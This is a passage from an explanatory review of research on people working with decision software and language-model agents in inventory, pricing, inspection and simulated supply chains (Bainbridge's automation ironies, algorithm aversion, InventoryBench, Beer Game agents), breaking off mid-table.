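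This result applies only to things the software can learn from its data. Fifty more weeks of sales data contain no information about roadworks that start next Monday. In the override condition, more data shrink only the part of s that past records could reveal.

Chen and colleagues identify three situations in which a guardrail can remain useful however much data the software has. One is competition that the data don't show. If two sellers have usually raised their prices together, a program with data on only one seller's prices will underestimate how many customers that seller would lose by raising its price alone, and so will recommend too high a price. A guardrail that matches the competitor's price whenever it is lower raises revenue, unless the competitor is charging far less than the equilibrium price, at which neither seller would gain by changing.

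Contaminated data have a similar effect. Suppose true demand is always 100 cartons, but a booking error adds 100 cartons to one record in ten. The forecast settles at 110, and collecting more records does not correct it. Capping the forecast at 90 or more would not increase the squared error. A cap of 95 would reduce it from 100 to 25, while a cap of 110 or more would change nothing. But the model leaves out statistical tests for outliers and estimation methods that resist them. A company that used these might remove much of the bias without a manager's cap.

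The third situation is a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation between price and demand. The manager finds which of the prices tried so far earned the most and restricts the software to the range between the next lower and next higher prices tried. If there are enough observations at each price and profit has a single peak, this range will contain the best price. However, this guardrail may not change the software's decision. In the paper's illustration, the best price is 4, the most profitable price tried is 5, and the manager allows anything from 4 to 6. The fitted line leads to a price of about 5.05, which is already within that range.

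### Why the best decision can be the wrong advice

A prescription may be the best one if people carry it out fully and a bad one if they carry out only part of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with a single number, the adherence level θ. At each step the person follows the software's policy with probability θ and otherwise returns to current practice:

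π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The software's policy is π_alg, current practice is π_base, and the policy actually carried out is π_eff.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A factory always orders a material on Monday, at a total cost of 1,000 euros. The software finds a better plan, which is to wait for new sales figures and order on Wednesday, at a cost of 900 euros. But the planners are not used to ordering on Wednesdays. If they wait on Monday and then return to their usual routine on Wednesday, nobody places the order and the line stops, which costs 3,000 euros. With an adherence of θ on each day, the expected cost is

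(1 − θ) · 1,000 + θ · [θ · 900 + (1 − θ) · 3,000]

At an adherence of 80 per cent, the cost is 1,256 euros, more than the factory paid before it had the software. The new plan saves money only if adherence exceeds about 95 per cent. At lower adherence, the software should recommend ordering on Monday.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that the software can avoid these losses by including the expected deviations in its calculation, which remains an ordinary optimisation problem of about the same difficulty. If θ and the model of the process are correct, the adjusted advice never does worse than current practice. When adherence is close enough to 1, the adjusted and unadjusted advice are the same.

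The problem arises only when one decision affects the next, as when stock carries over from week to week or a machine wears out. When decisions are independent, as with the newsvendor's daily orders, partial adherence reduces the benefit but doesn't change the best recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested their method through calculations on a standard model from the research literature, not in a plant. In the model, a machine passes through eight conditions from good to broken, and the operator decides when to repair it. If the operator's habit was never to repair, unadjusted advice gave a return up to 13.34 per cent lower than adjusted advice, with no loss at an adherence of 0.88 or more. If the operator already repaired the machine once it broke, the largest loss was 4.01 per cent.

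Partial adherence can also help. Suppose that whenever the planners depart from the software's plan on Wednesday, they phone a local supplier the software has no record of, and the total cost is 500 euros. If they follow the software's plan half the time, the average cost is 850 euros, which is less than the cost of following either plan throughout. This can happen only if the software's policy isn't the best one available.

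The model's main weakness is that it treats deviations as unrelated to what the planner knows. If she departs from the plan mostly when she has a good reason, the calculation will overstate the harm. Adherence may also change as planners gain experience, but won't necessarily rise to the right level. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a rational person learns how accurate the machine is only when she chooses to act. A quality inspector might be in this position if she finds out whether a suspicious batch is defective only when she opens it. In some cases such a person never learns the machine's true accuracy and keeps overruling it occasionally. Before introducing a system, a company can at least calculate how it would perform at several levels of adherence, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend.

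### Where to place a limited number of checks

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study which steps of an AI system's work a person should check when it isn't possible to check them all. In their model, the AI system produces one component at a time over T stages, and a person reviews the work K times. The best schedule minimises the sum of the remaining error and the cost of the reviews.

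Under the model's assumptions, the expected error of a new component depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review, and it grows with that number. A review reduces the expected error in the components produced since the previous review to a fixed fraction, κ, of its earlier value. Later reviews also take more effort, because the reviewer has more to read.

If reviews cost nothing, the best schedule spaces them almost evenly, with the gaps before each review differing by at most one stage. If later reviews cost more, each gap must be at least as long as the one before. With ten stages, three reviews, a κ of 0.2 and a moderate reading cost, an optimal schedule places the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. If the cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews belong in the first few stages.

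Luo and Ding tested six schedules for checks on two tasks, with language models playing the worker, the human reviewer and the judge. For 40 literature reviews, checks after stages 1, 4 and 9 scored 5.06 out of 10. Checks after stages 7, 8 and 9 scored negligibly lower, at 5.05, but required the reviewer to read 60 per cent more text. For ten web pages, checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74, while late checks scored 6.58. An evenly spaced schedule scored 7.56, within the margin of error of the best. The tests therefore support early checks mainly as a way to reduce reading time.

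The assumptions fit some factory projects, such as planning a new production line in ten steps that build on each other. An early mistake about floor space affects every later step, and the plan takes longer to read as it grows. The assumptions fit routine operations much less well. This week's replenishment order takes no longer to check than last week's, and when every review takes the same effort, the theory again implies almost even spacing. A reviewer also can't recall an order that a supplier has already delivered, whereas they could still rewrite an earlier section of a report. Errors in operations are more likely in a week with a promotion, a new product or a port strike, rather than growing steadily with the time since the last check, so a planner who can make only three checks would do better to save them for those weeks.

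### Bainbridge's ironies

So far, the planner's signal s and her error b have had fixed sizes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people less able to intervene. She wrote mainly about the process industries, where operators run continuous production from a control room, with some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge argues that when designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, the designers' own errors remain, and the operators are left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target, and an experienced operator who spends years only watching can become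 an inexperienced one. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, since they develop and retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted the concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. Someone who suddenly has to take over has had no such preparation. And because a takeover usually means something has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than normal.

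Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to experiments Bainbridge cited. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her most serious objection is that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then gives the operator the "impossible task" of judging whether those decisions are right.

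In the override condition, s shrinks as the operator loses touch with the process, and b grows as skill fades. A planner might start with standard deviations of 15 for s and 10 for b, and after five years of approving orders have 10 for s and 15 for b. Her overrides would then make decisions worse, even though the company's rules and software had stayed the same.

One of the remedies Bainbridge discussed is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This maintains their manual skill and some awareness of the plant's state, but mostly under normal conditions, so they get little practice with rare faults. The equivalent in planning would be for planners to set the orders for a few products without seeing the software's proposal. If the company chose the products at random, it could also compare the planners' results with the software's and see whether b was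 growing. The company would lose whatever the software would have saved on those products.

Operators can practise handling rare faults on simulators. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, she recommended training in general problem-solving strategies. She called it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Plants where operators rarely need to intervene may have to spend the most on training, which reduces the savings that justified the automation.

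Another remedy is to automate the response to a failure instead of relying on a person to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response essential, and she held that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and failure would be unacceptable. With an automatic response, people don't have to react quickly, but someone still has to find the fault and restart the plant. In replenishment, a safe fallback might be to repeat last week's order until a planner has looked at the problem.

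Handing routine decisions back to people has mixed effects. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. A planner with 50 products might well be able to make more of the decisions herself, but one with 5,000 could not.

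None of these remedies lets people check a calculation that is beyond them. Bainbridge suggested that if operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this isn't the most efficient technically. Otherwise they can judge only whether a decision is broadly acceptable. Private information partly answers her objection. The store manager, who knows that the road will be closed, can see that one of the optimisation's assumptions is wrong without repeating the calculation. She won't find an error in the calculation itself unless it leads to an order that looks absurd.

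The strength of Bainbridge's argument also depends on the setting. A control-room operator may have seconds or minutes to decide, while a supply planner often has hours, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Both are likely to lose knowledge gradually, however. Almost thirty years after her paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to look for ironies that persisted. Case studies can show whether the problem still exists, but trials that compare trained with untrained operators are needed to find out how many hours of simulator practice would prevent it.

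## Laboratory experiments on people working with recommendations

Researchers running an experiment know the right answer, so they can count separately how often people reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice, which a company can't do if it only logs its planners' overrides. Many participants in these experiments are students or online workers who make forecasts, play an inventory game or judge job applicants. However, one experiment on inspection took place in a Siemens factory with its own workers.

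### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the under-use of algorithms its name. In its experiments, participants chose whether their reward would depend on the future forecasts of an algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

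Replenishment software is especially likely to provoke this reaction because even its best orders sometimes visibly fail. In the carton example, the best order of 117 sells out in one period in four. A planner who trusted the software less after each empty shelf would soon give up on it, even though it was working as intended.

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In three studies, participants with an incentive to forecast well chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. According to the abstract, this preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make.

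Letting people adjust a recommendation within limits can add little to costs. Suppose the software prescribes 117 cartons and the planner may change the order by up to 10 either way. If her changes contain no information about demand, the expected cost rises from about 32 euros per period to at most 35. If she ignores the software and orders 100, it rises to 40. Unlike the participants, though, a planner whose employer has already chosen the software can't decline to use it and can only override it more or less often.

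Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, hold that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and note that many people rely on algorithms for web searches, film recommendations and financial advice. This is compatible with the view that people normally distrust algorithms if the distrust sets in mainly after they have seen an algorithm err. A planner might then accept a new system too readily in its first weeks and become too reluctant to use it after its first conspicuous failure.

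### Inspecting circuit boards with and without heatmaps

Both kinds of error are easy to count in inspection, because each product is either sound or defective. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) studied 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, with an average of almost 14 years of working experience. Each had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, to examine the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component.

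Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100 that the software had calculated. A score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly selected some workers to also see a heatmap, which highlighted where the software had detected a deviation from a faultless board. Both groups saw the same quality scores.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defective boards found | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
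|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Software alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | n/a | n/a |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The heatmap raised it by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. The heatmap didn't slow the workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per image.

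Workers without heatmaps, who saw only the software's score, accepted 13.6 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 3.1 per cent for workers with heatmaps. Judging from its accuracy figures, the software misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. On average, a worker without heatmaps accepted fewer than one of these five errors but rejected about 13 of the 195 correct assessments. Under-use of the advice therefore caused far more errors than over-use. These workers missed about five defective boards each, so they must have approved at least three that the software had flagged.

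A likely reason is that a low score gives the worker nothing specific to check. She may search the whole board for a few seconds, find nothing and approve it. With a heatmap, she can see that the highlighted socket is empty, or that the highlighted spot is only dust. Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit because they can compare the heatmap with what they know about the product. But when the researchers repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, the heatmap also raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so much of the benefit probably comes from showing people where to look.

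A second experiment, with 113 radiologists in the United States, shows that heatmaps don't always protect against wrong advice. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. With the heatmap, they followed correct advice more often (82.1 per cent, compared with 72.4 without it) but rejected wrong advice less often (50.8 per cent, compared with 57.7). Accuracy still rose because the software was usually right. Perhaps the results of the two experiments differ because a worker can see whether a component is missing, while a highlighted shadow on an X-ray remains ambiguous.

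The Siemens experiment had no group that worked without software, so it can't show whether the score alone helped or harmed. Defects also appeared in 14 per cent of the images, more than inspectors normally encounter. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint but argue that it hardly affects a comparison between two groups who saw the same images.

At these error rates, in a plant where one board in 200 was defective, a worker with only the score would reject about 48 good boards out of 1,000 and catch four of the five defective ones. A worker with a heatmap would reject only about four good boards. These figures assume that people check as carefully when they rarely find a defect. Bainbridge's evidence that visual attention fades after half an hour gives reason to doubt this, since the whole experimental session lasted barely longer than that.

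### A formula, a language model and both together

Unlike an inspector, who must approve or reject, a planner who disagrees with a recommended order can adjust it partway towards the quantity they prefer. Baek and colleagues studied this kind of decision in February 2026, testing first whether a large language model could improve on the base-stock policy and then whether a person could improve on both.

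Their benchmark, InventoryBench, contains 1,320 simulated ordering problems. In 720 of them, demand is artificial and follows one of ten patterns, such as a sudden jump, a trend or a seasonal cycle. The other 600 use sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Deliveries arrive immediately, after four periods, or unreliably, with some orders lost. The critical fractile is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The table gives the results for the model Gemini 3 Flash, scored as before by its profit relative to the profit from meeting all demand with no leftovers.

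| Who does what | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base-stock policy alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Language model estimates demand, policy calculates the order | 0.501 |
| Policy recommends an order, language model decides | 0.538 |

The best division of labour depended on the deliveries. When they were reliable, the best approach was to have the language model estimate demand and leave the calculation to the policy. This combination scored 0.537 on the H&M products, compared with 0.486 for the policy alone. The language model could infer from the date and the product description that swimwear would sell in spring and not in November.

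When orders could disappear, the same combination scored only 0.218, because the policy kept counting lost goods as in transit. Letting the language model decide raised the score to 0.385. In one case, the policy recommended ordering no strap tops because 936 were supposedly in transit. The language model worked out that several shipments would never arrive, reduced the in-transit figure to 390 and ordered 210.

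The language model also mistook random variation for patterns. In a test with stable demand averaging about 100, demand reached 145 in one period. With a standard deviation of 25, a figure that high occurs by chance about once in 28 periods, but the model treated it as a shift in demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Actual demand was 115, then 89. Across all tests with stable demand and reliable deliveries, the language model alone scored 0.653 and the policy scored 0.802.

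The language model also responded little to costs. Stock should be left over more often when the critical fractile is higher. As the fractile rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods with leftovers rose from 47 to 60 per cent under the policy, but only from 74 to 76 per cent under the language model.

These results vary between language models. For H&M products with unreliable deliveries and a critical fractile of 0.95, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.623, while GPT-5 Mini scored 0.275, barely more than the policy's 0.250. A company can't assume that one language model will detect lost shipments because another did.

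### Three ways to share the decision with a person

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people play an inventory game in a classroom. Each person was to play three games, one each for a swimwear product, a blazer and a pair of trousers. The researchers randomly assigned a different working arrangement to each of a player's games. Some players didn't finish, which left 187 games. For comparison, the researchers ran the same three games without people.

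| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, no person | 0.376 |
| Policy advises the person, who decides | 0.466 |
| Policy advises the language model, which decides, no person | 0.482 |
| Policy and language model advise the person, who decides | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person may give guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved on the policy, and they improved on the language model when they made the final decision themselves. They saw the model's written reasons as well as its recommended quantity. Both improvements were statistically significant in preregistered tests.

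In the guidance arrangement, which is closer to a human on the loop, the language model placed the orders and the player could type advice every four periods. On average, this did no better than leaving the model alone. The advice may have come too late, since the model could place several orders before the next pause, and it still had to turn a remark such as "be conservative" into a number. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

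Players departed from the language model's advice mainly in three situations. They often changed the order right after a jump in demand. With the blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In the trousers game, a quarter of all orders never arrived. The model sometimes failed to detect these losses and followed the policy's recommendation, while players ordered more. One player who could only give the model guidance told it to "ignore the in-transit inventory".

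None of this was private information, because the model had the same dates, product descriptions and delivery records. Baek and colleagues argue that people and language models contribute the same kind of judgement, and that combining them works because their errors are only partly correlated. For example, if the errors in each one's demand estimates have a standard deviation of 20 cartons and a correlation of 0.5, the error in the average of the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 17.3 cartons.

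The players beat the base-stock policy partly because it lacked rules that a programmer could add. A rule that wrote off long-overdue orders would have helped with the trousers, and Baek and colleagues note that one could add statistical tests for changes in demand. They deliberately kept the policy simple because no fixed set of additions would cover every possible surprise.

### How many players gained

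When people work with a language model, their average score can be higher than both the model's score and the average of people working without it, even if no individual scores higher than both they and the model would have scored alone. For example, weak players might copy the model and match its score, while strong players ignore it and score what they would have scored anyway.

To rule this out, Baek and colleagues compare two scores for each person. The first, a, is the better of what the person would score without the language model and what the model would score without the person. The second, b, is what they score together. A person gains if b is larger than a. Nobody plays the same game both ways, so no one can observe both scores for the same player, but the researchers prove a lower bound on the share of people who gain:

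P(b > a) ≥ the largest value of Fa(t) − Fb(t) over all scores t

Here Fa(t) is the share of people whose a is at or below t, and Fb(t) is the same share for b.

Suppose 70 per cent of people have an a of 0.5 or less, but only 30 per cent have a b of 0.5 or less. Then at least 40 per cent of people have an a of 0.5 or less and a b above 0.5, so at least 40 per cent gained. The true share may be higher, because people can also gain without crossing 0.5.

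The estimated bounds for the three games were 60.5, 30.2 and 35.9 per cent. "Without the language model" means with the policy's advice, so these figures don't compare the collaboration with unaided people.

The estimates are also probably too high, because the method picks the score at which the gap between the groups is largest. The 187 games were spread over three products and three arrangements, or about 21 players in each combination. The largest gap between two groups of that size from the same population would average about 17 percentage points by chance. The first game's bound is well above that, but the other two are less convincing. Similarly, the average individual gain was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the first game (0.048, compared with −0.012 in the second and 0.022 in the third).

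### Why most human–AI teams do worse

In most experiments, a person working with software does worse than the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite an earlier count by Hemmer and colleagues, who found 53 articles that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

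The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with advice, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

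This may explain much of the success in the inventory game, because the two sides were nearly equal, at 0.466 for players with the policy's advice and 0.482 for the language model. The language model did especially well in the blazer game, the only one where the average individual gain was negative, though within the margin of error.

The arithmetic of averaging leads to the same pattern. Suppose the person's and the model's estimates both have standard deviations of 20, with a correlation of 0.5. If a better model cuts its error to 10 and the correlation stays the same, the plain average has an error of 13.2, worse than the model alone, and the best weight for the person's estimate is zero. As models improve, a team like the one in the classroom could lose its advantage even if its people perform as well as before, unless they have information that the model doesn't use.

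The kind of decision may matter too. About 85 per cent of the pooled results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and there the combination fell short by 0.27. Tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing a text, showed a gain of 0.19, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. An order quantity fits neither category neatly, because a player who wants 80 cartons when the model recommends 120 can settle on 100, whereas an inspector must either approve or reject a board. Baek and colleagues point to the linked decisions, delayed feedback and rich context of inventory control.

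The one success with three products may also need little explanation, because it is well within the range of results in the meta-analysis. Those results varied widely between experiments, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

The Siemens experiment partly fits the general pattern. Workers who saw only a score did worse than the software, while those who saw heatmaps did slightly better. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and they suggest that researchers study them less. Some kinds of explanation may still help, even if the average effect is not significant. An inspector can use a heatmap to check the advice by eye in a second or two, which few explanations of a demand forecast would allow.

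### Changing the question, the display or the workload

If people do poorly at combining their own knowledge with the software's advice, a company can change what it shows them or asks them to do. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong worked on making the algorithm more transparent. In replenishment, the order screen could state that the forecast includes past sales, holidays and planned promotions but not road closures. The planner would then know not to add cartons for a holiday, and that any road closure still has to be considered.

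Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed asking people for their private information instead of the final decision. Suppose the planner's errors would have a standard deviation of 15 cartons when she estimates normal demand in her head from the sales history, and 10 when she estimates the effect of the roadworks. If she names the whole order, the two errors combine to a standard deviation of about 18. If she states only how many sales will be lost to the roadworks, she contributes only the error of 10, and the software estimates normal demand from the history. However, she can then no longer alter the order directly, and the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can change its output. A company could ask for the information first and still allow a small change at the end.

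Software can also give advice mainly on the cases that people get wrong, as in the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess. They derive a method for companies that have records only of unassisted decisions. If people are more likely to follow advice where they would otherwise decide badly, the software should learn from their mistakes as well as from the outcomes. A planner who regularly orders too little before public holidays but is otherwise reliable would then get recommendations before holidays and none for much of the rest of the year.

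A stricter version of this idea gives people and software separate parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that used a fixed division. The average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the approach remains largely untested.

Workload also affects adherence. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, Snyder, Keppler and Leider showed that workers' compliance with an algorithm in a service system varies with how heavily the system is used. A manager can therefore change adherence by changing how many decisions each person has to make, without changing the software. Higher adherence helps when people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. The Siemens workers given only a score mostly erred by rejecting correct advice, so following the software more often would have made them more accurate. A planner whose software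 can't detect lost shipments would benefit more from having time to check its recommendations.

### Students, small stakes and short sessions

Participants in these experiments usually have little to lose. The inventory game was voluntary and had no effect on grades, and the Siemens workers received their normal pay regardless of how well they inspected. A planner at work may have to explain an empty shelf to her manager, and she could find the software's order easier to defend than one she had changed herself. In a company that blames planners for waste, she might cut orders that she would have left unchanged in a classroom.

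The game was also simpler than real replenishment. Players managed one product at a time and learned the full demand in every period, even after selling out, whereas a shop records only its sales. Players also had no private information, such as news from a supplier or knowledge of nearby roadworks, so the game probably understates what an experienced planner can add. It probably also overstates how carefully a planner with 5,000 recommendations to review would check each one.

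A 35-minute session also cannot show the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The Siemens workers who rejected 97 per cent of the wrong advice had probably gained most of their experience without such software. An inspector who had always worked with heatmaps might accept more of the wrong advice.

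## Simulated supply chains run by language models

In the classroom game, a language model managed the stock of a single shop. In a real supply chain, the shop's supplier also has a planner or a program that reacts to the shop's orders, so when one firm orders the wrong amount, the next firm responds to that amount as demand. Researchers study this with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s that many business schools still use. They have recently begun to fill its roles with LLM agents, large language models set up to take actions such as placing orders. All the evidence in this section comes from simulations, in which the firms mostly distribute a finished product.

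### Four firms and one order a week

The game has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order. In the version used in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 dollars a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1 dollar. The players share the goal of a low total cost, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

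Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. This small change is enough to cause the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more and more widely from the retailer up to the factory. In an invented example, every firm tries to hold two weeks of forecast demand in stock, and moves its forecast halfway towards each order it receives. For simplicity, orders and deliveries are immediate.

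| Cases per week | Before the change | Week of the change | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| Factory produces | 4 | 68 | 4 |

The retailer sells 8 cases and raises its forecast from 4 to 6, so it wants 12 cases in stock instead of 8. It orders 8 to replace what it sold and 4 to build up stock. The wholesaler does the same with the order for 12, and although each firm follows a reasonable rule, the factory ends up producing 68 cases in a week when customers bought 8. Delays make the swings worse, because players who have ordered 30 cases but not yet received any tend to order them again.

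### Language models in all four roles

Long and colleagues had copies of one language model play all four firms, each seeing only its own stock, backlog, orders and deliveries. They compared the costs with those of 12 Georgia Tech cohorts of more than 100 students altogether. The table shows the average total cost of a 20-week game in dollars. The second column of figures covers games in which a central program told every agent what customers had bought that week. The budget cap limited what each agent could spend on orders.

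| Player | No help | Demand shared | Budget cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | n/a |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |
| Student teams | 3,207 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The best configuration cost 652 dollars, 80 per cent less than the student average. Most of the saving came from the choice of model, since Qwen-3 4B without any help was already 77 per cent cheaper than the students. This very small model is listed in the detailed results as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so the paper is inconsistent about which model was used.

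The student average is a weak benchmark because four of the 11 teams included pulled it up, even after Long and colleagues left out a team with a cost of 208,920 dollars. The median team's cost was 1,735 dollars, lower than that of GPT-5 mini without help, and the best team's was 695.50 dollars, close to that of the best configuration. The comparison also lacks a textbook ordering rule such as the base-stock policy.

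Newer models generally did much better than older ones. Costs fell by 70 per cent from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and by 82 per cent from Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

Sharing more data did not always help. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut costs by 69 per cent when GPT-4o mini ran the supply chain, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Sharing data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect.

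The wording of the instructions also affected costs. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with a more specific goal, the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. The new wording raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22 per cent and Qwen's by 70 per cent, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15 per cent. These figures contradict the paper's claim that the effect on advanced models was negligible. A company that rewords its instructions, or moves them to a new model, would therefore have to test the agents again.

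### Different orders from the same demand

A model's average cost can hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model with the same demand, rules and instructions. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 dollars, but its worst run cost 8,644 dollars. The standard deviation of cost was 45 per cent of the mean for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen-3 4B.

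Orders differed between runs that should have been identical, in a pattern that Long and colleagues call agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect describes swings within a single run. For each firm and week, they compared the orders placed in the 30 runs. The retailer's orders were almost the same every time, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. Within each firm, the spread also grew from week to week. An agent that happened to order a little more in week 5 had different stock in week 8, so it made its next decision from a different position.

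The variance of an order q can be split into two parts, where D is customer demand:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

Some of the variation in orders comes from changes in demand. The rest comes from the agents' own inconsistency and remains even when demand is known. To isolate this second part, Long and colleagues held demand at four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences were still largest near the factory.

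Their mathematical model shows how little inconsistency this takes. Suppose each firm's stock target is θ weeks of forecast demand plus a random error with variance σ², and its forecast moves by a share λ towards the latest order. With constant demand, the variance of the orders placed by the k-th firm from the customer is at least

2σ² · (1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), with Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

In the earlier example, θ is 2 and λ is 0.5, so Γ is about 4.3. If the error in each target has a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases and the factory's at least 14.5. The formula is only approximate for a real chain because the model allows negative orders.

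A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, but the spread between runs remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, and that asking for more answers only repeats faulty reasoning, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring goods in transit.

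A vote can fail when the model's answers are almost evenly split. Suppose the model includes the goods in transit in 52 per cent of its answers and orders 8 cases, and leaves them out in the other 48 per cent and orders 30. If each vote used 100 answers, the order for 30 would still win about one vote in three. A few such votes would make two runs diverge, and their agents would then receive different questions.

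### A budget cap or more training

Long and colleagues tested two remedies that change the orders themselves. One is a budget cap, which limits each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. The cap doesn't change the model's reasoning, but it prevents an agent from repeatedly placing huge orders in reaction to running out of stock.

The other remedy is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its own decisions. The training program had the model play groups of games against artificial demand and compared the costs within each group. It then made decisions that had led to lower costs more likely and those that had led to higher costs less likely. After training, a copy of the model played each firm, again seeing only that firm's own situation.

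| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of mean | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
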